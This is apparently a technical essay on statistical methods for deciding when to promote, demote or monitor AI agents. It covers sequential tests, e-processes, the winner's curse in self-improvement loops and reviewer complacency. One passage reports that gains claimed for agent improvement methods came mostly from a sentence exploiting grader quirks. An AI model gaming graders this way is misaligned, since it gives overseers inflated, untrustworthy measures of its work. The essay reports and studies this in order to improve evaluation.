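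Zeloni and colleagues also treat the two runs as independent even when both versions face the same cases, which overstates the uncertainty in the difference. This leads to more reviews under the stricter profile but makes blocking less likely, because the extra uncertainty pulls ρ towards 0.5 and away from 0.8. They say instead that it makes the gate err towards both review and block. The simulation used independent data, so it doesn't measure this effect.

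### A higher bar

The simplest way to avoid false promotions is to require a score above the standard. For the 95% standard and a test of 100 tasks, the price is as follows:

| Successes required | Weaker agent (92%) passes | Better agent (97%) fails | Wrong promotions, if one candidate in five is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 18% | 8% | 44% |
| 96 | 9% | 18% | 31% |
| 97 | 4% | 35% | 18% |
| 98 | 1% | 58% | 10% |

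Measurement laboratories have a rule for setting this margin. A guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, shows how to use an item's measured value and the uncertainty of the measurement to calculate the probability that the item meets a lower limit. To be 95% sure that it does, a laboratory needs a measured value 1.64 standard uncertainties above the limit. The address agent would need 98 successes to meet this rule.

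The 95% figure holds when the errors are roughly normal and little is known about the agent beforehand. If the retailer already knows that four in five candidates are weak, it needs a larger margin, because about 10% of its promotions would be wrong even with a bar of 98. With that bar, it would also reject more than half of the better agents.

### A zone of no decision

A gate with a middle zone requires fewer tasks when the first result is clear. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes plans in which an inspector may take another sample before deciding. The retailer could promote an agent that gets 97 or more of the first 100 tasks right and reject one that gets 92 or fewer. An agent that gets 93 to 96 right would take another 100 tasks and need at least 190 successes across all 200.

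This plan promotes the weaker agent 8.6% of the time and rejects the better one 4.0% of the time, roughly halving both error rates. It uses an average of about 141 tasks for the weaker agent and 134 for the better one. Giving every agent 200 tasks would produce similar error rates of about 7% and 4%. These figures again assume that tasks are independent, and they hold only if the retailer fixes both stages in advance. If a manager adds a second hundred tasks only when a favoured agent has failed, that agent gets an extra chance to pass.

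If the evidence is weak, the middle zone can include almost every case. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) shows this with data on materials rather than agents, using one predicted property of a material to make decisions about another property, its band gap. A cautious rule decided only 2.46% of cases at once and sent the rest for measurement, which left 0.128% false decisions. The extra measurements were worth buying as long as each cost less than about 21% of the cost of a false decision. A retailer can likewise compare the price of another test with the harm of a wrong promotion.

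### Separate bars for promotion and demotion

The retailer can set the demotion bar below the promotion bar. Suppose an agent still needs 95 to be promoted but loses its permission only if it scores below 92. The better agent's chance of a false demotion in a year of monthly tests then falls from 64% to about 4%. But the weaker agent, once promoted, stays in service for about 2.5 tests on average instead of 1.2.

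*Eureka* (2026), a design for scientific agents, uses two thresholds to keep its software from switching repeatedly between general and specialised ways of working, and derives a limit on the number of switches. The limit concerns stability, so an agent on the wrong side of the standard can still stay there as long as its score remains between the two thresholds.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

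A sequential test checks the evidence after every task. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the evaluator compares how likely the results are under two chosen success rates. For 97% against 92%, the running total after s successes and f failures is

L = s × ln(0.97/0.92) + f × ln(0.03/0.08) ≈ 0.053s − 0.981f

To keep both error rates near 5%, the retailer promotes the agent when L reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and rejects it when L falls to −2.94. Fifty-six successes in a row are enough for promotion, and each failure adds about 19 to the number of successes required.

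A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 225 tasks. The sequential test needs roughly 125 on average for the better agent and 100 for the weaker one. No other test with these error rates needs fewer tasks on average at those two success rates. An agent with a 95% success rate takes the longest to test, nearly 200 tasks on average, and the guarantee doesn't cover it because its success rate lies between the other two.

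The guarantee also requires independent tasks and an agent that doesn't change during the test. *AgentAssay*, which uses this method to look for falls in quality, warns that a supplier may return a stored answer to a repeated request or update the model halfway through. The paper reports using 78% fewer runs, but every agent in that experiment passed every run, so the result doesn't show whether the method catches a worse agent. Its worked example gives an average of 34 runs for an agent whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, but its own formula gives about 54. A team that budgets for 34 runs would often run out of money before reaching a verdict.

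### Tests that allow any stopping time

An ordinary confidence interval is valid when the number of tasks is fixed in advance. If the retailer recalculates it after every task and stops at the first favourable result, the chance of a false promotion grows with each recalculation. Pollanen gives the same warning about the bounds in his procedure.

An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If the agent is no better than the standard, the measure's expected value is at most 1 whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. To test whether the address agent is better than 92%, the retailer can multiply the measure by 0.97/0.92 after each success and by 0.03/0.08 after each failure, and promote the agent if the measure ever reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, explains that the chance of ever reaching 1/α by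 luck is at most α. A 92% agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of promotion, however long the retailer goes on testing. A 97% agent needs about 140 tasks on average to be promoted.

Proving that the better agent exceeds the actual 95% standard takes many more tasks, about 610 on average, because 97% is so close to 95%. A weak agent may never reach either boundary, so the retailer still needs to limit the number of tasks.

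The guarantee holds if a substandard agent's chance of success on the next task, given everything so far, never exceeds the limit being tested, so the tasks don't have to be fully independent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to audits in which people choose the next test based on earlier results. In *CELEUS*, the model must be fixed before the evaluators draw the test pool. A developer who changes the agent and starts again at 1 gets a new 5% chance of wrongly promoting a substandard agent, and five such restarts could add up to 23%. Allowing 1% for each of the five would keep the total within 5%.

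Some agents check their own work and release an answer when a verifier's score is high enough. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies an e-process to that decision. The formula above doesn't work here because the probability distribution of the verifier's scores is unknown. Instead, the method converts the scores into p-values, calibrated on failures, and builds the e-process from those. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the p-values are.

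### Watching for a decline

Before promotion, the retailer wants to know whether an agent is good enough. Afterwards it wants to know whether the agent has got worse. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for this second question. After each checked task the retailer updates a total:

S = max(0, previous S + 17) after a failure

S = max(0, previous S − 1) after a success

It demotes the agent when S reaches 51. Three failures in a row are enough, while a failure followed by 17 successes is forgotten. (The numbers 17 and 51 suit this example and would be different for other success rates.)

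If tasks are independent, the chart gives a false alarm for the better agent about once every 1,250 tasks on average, roughly as often as the monthly test with a bar of 95. But if the agent's true rate falls to 92% when the total is at zero, the chart detects the fall after about 85 tasks on average. The monthly test takes about 122, even if the fall happens just as a new test begins. The chart is faster because it can signal in the middle of a month.

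A CUSUM controls only the average time between false alarms, so any agent that sometimes fails will eventually trigger it. After an alarm, it makes sense to run a new test with a fixed error rate while the clerk checks the agent's changes. *AgentAssay* credits an earlier tool, agentrial, with a CUSUM detector for agents. *Adaptive auditing* points to e-detectors, which look for a change using methods related to the e-process.

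### Measuring a gate's real error rates

All these error rates come from assumptions about the agents and the tests. To measure them directly, the retailer would have to run its gate on many agents whose quality it already knew. In Pollanen's method, the evaluator sorts known candidates into acceptable and unacceptable, counts how many of each pass, and uses exact binomial bounds to find the lowest precision consistent with the counts. The evaluator can choose among several gates if it lists them beforehand and makes each bound stricter to allow for the choice.

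The method needs a huge number of candidates when good ones are rare. Pollanen finds that with 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, a shortlist of 20 gates and a precision target of 99%, about 221,000 unacceptable candidates would all have to fail, even if the gate is known to pass at least 30% of the acceptable ones. The retailer has only four weak candidates for each good one. To certify a single gate at 90% precision, it would still need about 330 weak agents to all fail, even if it knew that the gate passes at least 40% of good agents. Saved versions from one training run wouldn't count as separate agents, because they tend to share the same faults.

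Individual answers are much easier to collect than agents. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts mark the answers from a pilot, then using the marks to choose a rule for releasing answers without review. One setting limits the error rate among released answers, and another limits the chance that the chosen rule's error rate exceeds that limit. The experts have to mark answers that the rule would release, since these may be easier or harder than the rest. For the address agent, the clerk's ordinary checks could supply several hundred such marks within days, so the retailer can realistically certify which changes need no check long before it could certify a gate for whole agents.

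## Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

Suppose the retailer builds 16 versions of its refund agent, tests them all and promotes the one with the highest score. That score probably overstates how well that version performs, because the winner usually came first partly by being good and partly by being lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the test tasks are representative and the grading is perfect.

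### Sixteen equal agents

Suppose all 16 versions have a true success rate of 80%, and each takes its own test of 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about 87%, which is 7 points too high. If the gate requires 85%, there is about an 89% chance that at least one version passes, even though none has a true success rate that high.

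The excess grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly:

| Equal candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in points | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

If the retailer tests the winner again on new tasks, it should expect the score to drop to 80%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A manager who doesn't expect the drop may conclude that the agent got worse after its promotion. The worst of the 16 should score about 73% the first time and 80% the second. A manager who rewrote its prompts in between should see an improvement of about 7 points even if the new prompts did nothing.

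The curse is weaker when candidates really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied it in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. The paper simulated three options with equally spaced true values, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the results. For three agents with true rates 4 points apart and a standard error of 4 points, the corrected figures imply that the winner's score is 2.2 points too high on average and that the best agent wins 73% of the time. At 8 points apart, the excess falls to 0.8 points and the best agent wins 92% of the time.

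### Correcting a winning score

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the decision-maker would have expected before seeing it. The simplest version, called shrinkage, moves every score part of the way towards the average, by an amount that can be calculated with a little algebra.

Let μ be the candidates' average true rate. One candidate's true rate is μ + t, where t is its real difference from the average, and its score is μ + t + ε, where ε is the measurement error. The retailer keeps a fraction b of the score's distance from the average:

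estimate = μ + b × (score − μ)

This estimate misses the true rate by bε − (1 − b)t. If e² is the variance of the errors, s² is the variance of the true rates, and the two are independent, the average squared miss is

b²e² + (1 − b)²s²

A large b lets in too much error, and a small b throws away real differences. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when be² = (1 − b)s². Solving for b gives

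b = s² / (s² + e²)

This is the reliability coefficient. It was 0.36 for the retailer's 100-refund tests, where the true rates had a standard deviation of 3 points and the scores had a standard error of 4. With b at 0.36, a version that scores 90% in a group with an average of 80% has an estimated true rate of 83.6%. If the true rates and the errors are both normally distributed, the estimate is right on average for every version with that score, including the winner, so the retailer doesn't need to correct further for having picked the best.

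The retailer can estimate μ and s² from the scores. This is a simple form of the hierarchical analysis that *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes to Smith and Winkler. If the 16 agents were equally good, the variance of the scores would be close to the error variance, so the estimate of s² would be near zero and every agent's estimate would be near 80%. But 16 scores give only a rough estimate of s², and the average is a poor guide to an agent that has little in common with the others.

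Shrinkage can also change the winner if the tests differ in length. Suppose one version scores 95% on 20 tasks and another scores 90% on 400. With the same average and spread as before, the estimates are 81.5% and 86.9%, so the version with the lower score is probably better.

When all the tests are equally long, shrinkage improves the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore separates the overstatement of the winner's score from regret, the amount lost by not choosing the truly best option. Among 16 equally good agents, the overstatement is 7 points and the regret is zero. In the paper's simulations, choosing the winner by uncorrected scores worked best, but other methods often gave a better estimate of how it would perform. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, so a manager may be unable to tell whether a new version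 beats the current one.

### Systems that keep whatever scores better

Some AI systems now improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how far these scores differ from true performance. Most of their runs used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each generation, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To estimate how good each chosen instruction really was, they tested it on a separate set of 600 tasks that played no part in the selection.

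In the exploratory part, each configuration ran three times for 20 generations. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. When the researchers selected rewrites by their scores on 16 tasks, the best rewrite's real lead over its generation's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

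These runs were flawed because the mistakes shown to the model came from the selection tasks, so a larger selection set also gave it more to learn from. Hu and Tang therefore wrote down five hypotheses and ran a new study with eight repetitions, new held-out tasks and a separate pool of mistakes. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations of model and task, and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, which used Banking77.

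On Banking77, the loops with 16 tasks showed a gain of 12.5 points, but the real change was a loss of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points to 24.2, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

The researchers also tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two published programs that search for better prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B and GEPA when they started from an instruction that was already good, as deployed agents usually do.

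| System and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Starting from a one-sentence prompt, GEPA with 16 selection tasks reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. Using more selection tasks made its reported gains accurate but didn't improve its prompts. A small set leaves more of a fixed budget for search, and by the end of the longer runs GEPA had tried 91 programs with 16 tasks and only 9 with 256. More tasks did improve the results on TREC for MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions. Its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 tasks and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 tasks,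 MIPROv2 reported a 5-point gain for prompts that were actually 1.6 points worse.

These scores are the optimisers' internal validation scores, and the GEPA paper reports its own results on separate test sets. All the experiments changed written instructions for question-answering tasks. An agent that takes many steps would add run-to-run noise, so picking the best-scoring candidate could well inflate its score more.

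### Lock-in

A version that wins by luck becomes the incumbent, which later candidates must beat. Suppose the retailer promotes a version that scored 87% but has a true rate of 80%. If the retailer then tests a new version with a true rate of 84% on 100 new tasks, the new version has only about a 17% chance of scoring above 87%. If the retailer retested both versions on new tasks, the new version would win about 74% of the time.

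Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is harder to determine precisely when every version faces the same tasks, as in their loops. A rewrite resembles the incumbent, so it may also do well on tasks that happened to favor the incumbent. The incumbent's score would then be easier to beat than it seems.

Their data fit the idea. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of changes that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in a model that assumes fresh tasks. A hidden bar would shrink the error in this way, since a candidate needs a larger real gain to clear it. But the researchers didn't isolate the cause, and they couldn't show that lock-in blocks many real improvements. About 14% of late candidates were better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, which is within the error of the 600-task check. Drawing new selection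 tasks in every generation should have removed the bar, but it didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, with three repetitions.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If "keep if better" accepts too many changes that scored higher by luck, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) does this with an e-process, a kind of test that remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops. Like McNemar's test, PACE ignores every task on which the old and new versions agree. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. PACE accepts the change if the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins even if there are no losses.

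Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models even smaller than most of those in the later study, using 40 tasks to select changes and 120 separate tasks to audit them. In one experiment, he planted a harmful instruction that the system could remove for a very large gain. PACE accepted only that improvement, while "keep if better" accepted three or more changes per run, and the audit found no benefit in 30% to 42% of them. In another experiment, no large gain was available. PACE accepted almost no changes, while "keep if better" accepted an average of 13 to 21 per run. The audit found no benefit in 72% to 100% of the changes "keep if better" accepted, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points under that rule.

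Hu and Tang were less encouraging. They ran three other rules through whole loops with 16 selection tasks:

- McNemar's test at the 5% level finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below "keep if better" on TREC, for the smaller and larger model.
- A rule that chose on half of the tasks and confirmed on the other half finished 1.6 points below it on average.
- A gate calibrated on a pilot run finished 2.1 points below it on average.

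The last two averages could be due to chance, but none of the rules beat "keep if better" overall. The study tested the published version of PACE only on isolated decisions, so it doesn't show how PACE would perform over a whole run.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Shawn's loops had either one enormous improvement to find or almost none, and a strict rule does well in both cases. On TREC, the first rewrites brought large real gains, but 16 tasks seldom provide enough evidence to satisfy a strict test. Shawn also found a milder version of this problem. When the planted gain was only about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them, while "keep if better" captured all 18. His guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so a run that tries 100 worthless changes could still accept five.

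The shrinkage formula helps to show when strictness pays. Let μ now stand for the average real effect of a proposed change and s² for the variance of these effects. The estimated real gain is positive only if

measured gain > −μ × e²/s²

If the average proposal does no harm, the best rule is "keep if better", which sets the threshold at zero. If the average proposal lowers the score by 2 points, with s = 3 and e = 4, the measured gain should exceed 3.6 points. Hu and Tang's calibrated gate, which was based on this reasoning, improved isolated decisions but not whole runs. They suggest that "keep if better" may already be stricter than it appears, because the incumbent's own score may have been lucky. For the retailer, a strict rule makes more sense once the agent is in service, because most changes to a good agent are likely to make it worse and each one requires collecting evidence again.

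### Improvements too small to detect

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in agents, using seven improvement methods, six models and 1,030 separate runs. They define a test's resolution as the smallest real improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that self-improving agents stall because the tests can't identify the good changes the agents propose.

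To test this, researchers had a model write 100 "skills" (sets of written advice) for tasks in Terminal-Bench. The best skill raised the success rate to 57.5%, against an average of 49.2%. That lead is subject to the winner's curse, since the best of 100 equally good skills would also score several points above the average. The researchers allowed for this when they picked the best skill for each task, and about 3.3 points of real advantage remained.

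In a second pool of 100 skills, choosing the higher score after one attempt identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. LLM judges that read the full record of each attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time. One attempt is very little evidence, so the result mainly shows that tiny tests are unreliable, but many improvement loops rely on tests that small.

The errors then accumulated. Over 16 runs with two methods, the loops' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues retested the same versions with eight attempts per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The tasks were the same both times, so luck in the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. Hu and Tang's models always chose the most likely token when solving tasks, which leaves little run-to-run noise. Their inflated scores therefore came mostly from the choice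 of tasks. A retailer's agent would be exposed to both run-to-run noise and luck in the choice of tasks.

Published comparisons of improvement methods have the same weakness. Across 171 results from nine papers, the new method scored a median of 3.4 points higher than the strongest competing method, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Detecting a real lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on one benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

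Some reported gains were far too large to be noise, but for many of those, one added sentence, typically an instruction for satisfying a quirk of the grader, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The hypothesis isn't settled. The evidence about individual skills comes only from Terminal-Bench, and GEPA's real gains in the October study didn't grow when it had a better test. But GEPA had fewer chances to search in that comparison, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis.

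### How reuse wears out a test set

A new set of 100 tasks gives an unbiased score for the first agent tested on it. Once the retailer has used the same tasks to choose among 16 versions, the winner's score tends to be too high, because the choice favors versions that got lucky. Developers who read the failures and fix them increase this bias, because they fit the agent to those particular tasks.

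Shawn argues that a larger set of tasks only postpones the problem, since the number of comparisons keeps growing, though the delay can be long. With 400 tasks per test, the retailer could compare nearly 3,000 equally good, independent versions before the best score was 7 points too high. But a larger set doesn't protect against changes that developers have tailored to its tasks.

The usual solution is to keep some tasks out of the selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and then bringing in new tasks. The method repeatedly splits these tasks, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure them, and averages the results. Its guarantee applies only to that shortlist. In the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scored 10 points higher received only about 11% more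 weight, so the result is closer to the shortlist's average than to the performance of the version a retailer would deploy.

Hu and Tang tried a simpler method, scoring the first instruction and the current one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used with 16 selection tasks. The extra scoring removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

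Fresh tasks don't help if the grading rewards the wrong thing. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows a related failure in matching refugees to cities. In a simulation where no policy could beat random assignment, estimates from a predictive model still showed employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data didn't prevent such errors, because the model was biased in ways that the matching policy exploited. An LLM judge could cause similar trouble. If a new version wins by writing confident explanations that the judge scores highly, it will win on fresh refunds too.

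Held-out tasks also stop being held out once they influence a choice. If the new version disappoints on the 64 tasks and the retailer looks for another version that does better on them, those tasks have become selection tasks. But while the agent only drafts, the clerk's checks produce newly marked refunds every day. The retailer could set aside 400 of them for each promotion decision, use them once, and then give them to the developers to practise on.

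## How decisions change the scores that follow

The retailer gets newly marked refunds every day only while its agent is drafting. If it retires the agent, it gets no more of them, and if it promotes the agent, the clerk checks fewer refunds. Either decision changes the data used for the next score. An unlucky or inflated score can then last a long time, because the data that would have corrected it never arrive.

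### Dropped agents keep their bad records

If many agents all have a true success rate of 80%, and the retailer gives each of them ten trial tasks and drops any that succeeds on fewer than seven, it will drop 12% of them by chance alone. The dropped agents average 57% on the trial, and the rest average 83%. After the remaining agents do another 90 tasks each, their average over all 100 tasks is 80.3%. The dropped agents get no more tasks, so their average stays at 57%.

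The average of all these records is 77.5%, although every agent's true rate is 80%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, averages come out too low when options that look good get more trials. This is consistent with the winner's curse, which makes the best score too high at the moment of choice. Further work then corrects that score but leaves the low scores as they were.

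Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that learners who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Both biases appear in the ten-task trial. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks when the order database is slow and on all of them when it is fast averages 80% if half of all days are slow. But if its trial falls on a single day, the retailer drops it 31% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent with a steady 80% success rate. A new agent that starts at 70% and would reach 90% after a month of fixes has a 35% chance of being dropped before it gets them. In the position paper *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025)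 argue, without measurements, that the same would happen in future markets for agents, where doubts about unproven agents would leave them fewer chances to gain experience.

The missing results also make it hard to judge the gate. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues discuss judges who decide on bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. In the same way, the retailer can count promoted agents that turned out badly, but it can't count rejected agents that would have done well. From its own records, the gate appears to make only one kind of mistake. (Banks try to fill this gap for refused loans with reject inference, and in hiring it causes range restriction.)

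Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in how often judges release defendants. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the outcomes of people released by a lenient judge help show what would have happened to those a stricter judge held, had they been released. A company whose managers differ in strictness could compare its agents in the same way, but it would need far more agents than most companies have.

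Some designs deliberately give work to agents that have had little of it. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chooses agents for a team with an upper confidence bound, a rule that adds a bonus for agents with few previous tasks. But the system first excludes every agent whose reputation is below a threshold, so an agent that falls below it after an unlucky start never gets the bonus. The penalty formula also subtracts an amount proportional to the task score, so an agent that scores close to zero loses almost nothing, although Lou and colleagues intend the lowest scores to bring the largest penalties.

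A shadow run is a more direct remedy. The dropped agent receives a copy of each new request and writes a decision, but nobody acts on it. The retailer compares each decision with the refund that the clerk approved. If an agent needs 70 successes in 100 shadow refunds to pass, one with a true rate of 80% passes 99% of the time and one with a true rate of 60% about 2%. The retailer should count only the new results. Adding the original ten would pull the average for the wrongly dropped agents down to 77.9%, because these agents were dropped for doing badly on those ten tasks.

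In a shadow run, the agent can't ask the customer a question, and the comparison is only as reliable as the clerk's decision. The refund agent may not need shadow runs, since an agent that goes back to drafting still gets its drafts marked. The loop is much stronger when an agent loses all its work.

### Reputation in a market for agents

Agents that stay in service don't all get the same amount of work. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which a score helps to decide who gets the next job. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't see its skill, only its price and its reputation for that type of job. After a job with quality y, between 0 and 1, the market updates two running totals:

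r = λ × old r + y

s = λ × old s + (1 − y)

The reputation is then

reputation = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

Here λ controls how quickly old jobs come to count for less, a is the community average, which gives newcomers a starting reputation, and W is the weight of that average. With λ = 0.85 and W = 1, as in some of the simulations, even a veteran's reputation is based on the equivalent of about seven jobs.

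Clients rank the bids, with some random variation, by

reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

A veteran agent whose work has always had a quality of 0.8, in a community with an average of 0.5, has a reputation of 0.76 (the 0.8 and 0.5 are invented). One complete failure lowers its reputation to 0.66, and the agent must then charge 20% less to keep the same place in the ranking. If it doesn't, it wins fewer jobs and has fewer chances to recover. Chiu and colleagues weaken this feedback loop by giving a benchmark test, similar to a shadow run, to agents that train or whose bids fail, and using the result to update their reputation.

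Software can also take on many jobs at once, so the agents with the best reputations can win most of the work. The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same share and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 types of job, each with its own reputation. A retailer that scores agents separately for refunds, address changes and product questions would give more of them a chance to do well in at least one area.

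When language models made the bids, a higher reputation didn't guarantee a larger market share. GPT-5 won 14.2% of the market with an average reputation of 2.80 out of 5, while a bidder following a simple fixed rule averaged 3.33 and won 5.2%. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share, 15.0%, largely by charging little more than half the client's budget. The simulation leaves out disputes and fake reviews, and its main experiments used a formula to generate the quality of the work. It can show how reputation affects who gets jobs, but it can't predict how concentrated a real market would be.

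### When better agents get harder tasks

It makes sense for a company with two refund agents to send the difficult cases to the better one. Suppose it receives 100 simple requests and 100 disputed ones. The software sends 80 of the disputed requests to agent A, which has the higher score, and 80 of the simple ones to agent B.

| | Simple refunds | Disputed refunds | Score on its own work | Score on an even mix |
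|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 80% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent B | 92% | 72% | 88.0% | 82.0% |

A is better at both kinds of refund, but its raw score is now 5 points lower. If the retailer compares raw scores, it will demote A for doing the work A was given because it had scored well.

Adjusting for difficulty solves this if the retailer knows what makes a refund difficult. The retailer calculates a success rate for each kind of refund and averages the rates with the same weights for both agents, which gives the last column of the table. The adjusted score has a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the raw score, because B handled only 20 disputed refunds. The method can't help if B received no disputed refunds, or if A's cases were harder in some way nobody recorded.

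Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe such loops in general terms in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data that it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after people start using a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is at a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

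In the simplest case, θ is a forecast of one agent's success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 75% of disputed ones. Each month the retailer uses the last score as its forecast, and raises the disputed share of the agent's refunds by 2.5 percentage points, starting from zero, for every point by which the forecast exceeds 75%. After a score of 95%, half of the next month's refunds are disputed, and the score falls to 85%. The retailer then sends the agent fewer disputed refunds and the score rises to 90%, then falls to 87.5%, and so on until it settles at the stable point of 88.3%. There, a third of the agent's refunds are disputed and the forecast matches its success rate.

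If the retailer reacts twice as strongly, the score alternates indefinitely between 95% and 75%, so a gate at 85% would promote and demote an unchanged agent in turn. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating leads to a single stable point if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, a one-point change in the forecast must change the next score by less than one point. They also showed that a stable model need not be the best one. The retailer can't tell from a steady 88.3% whether a third of disputed refunds is a sensible share for this agent.

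Random assignment avoids the need to measure difficulty. The retailer could set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests, divide them at random between A and B, and compare the agents only on those. With 500 requests each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the comparison would usually detect a true gap of 5.5 points. B would get some disputed refunds wrong that A would have got right, so a clerk should check this group before the retailer pays any refunds.

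### Fewer corrections or less checking

Promotion on the basis of few corrections assumes that the clerk still looks for mistakes. If e is the share of drafts with an error and d is the share of those errors that the clerk catches, the observed correction rate is

correction rate = e × d

An agent that gets 10% of its drafts wrong has a correction rate of 9% when the clerk catches nine errors in ten. After some weeks of mostly good drafts, the clerk may be catching only three in ten, and the rate falls to 3%. Weber and Taneja's scheme requires the correction rate to have fallen and to be below a limit. If that limit were 5%, the agent would meet both conditions while making as many mistakes as it did on the first day. If the organisation has no automatic quality score, the only other condition for promotion is a manager's signature, and the manager is probably looking at the same correction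 rate. The scheme therefore also includes monitoring how carefully reviewers check, partly by planting errors from time to time.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. The review found that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. It predates agents based on language models, but a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds while answering the phone is in much the same position as the people studied.

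Once the agent issues refunds by itself, the retailer learns about mistakes mostly from complaints, which are a biased sample. A customer who receives too little will write in, but one who receives $40 too much probably won't. An agent that becomes more generous could therefore have fewer recorded errors and higher customer ratings while costing the retailer more.

Seeded errors make it possible to measure d. The retailer prepares drafts with known mistakes, mixes them into the clerk's queue without marking them, and counts how many the clerk catches. The software must stop any seeded draft that the clerk approves, so that no money goes out. The estimate is then

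error rate = correction rate / share of seeded errors caught

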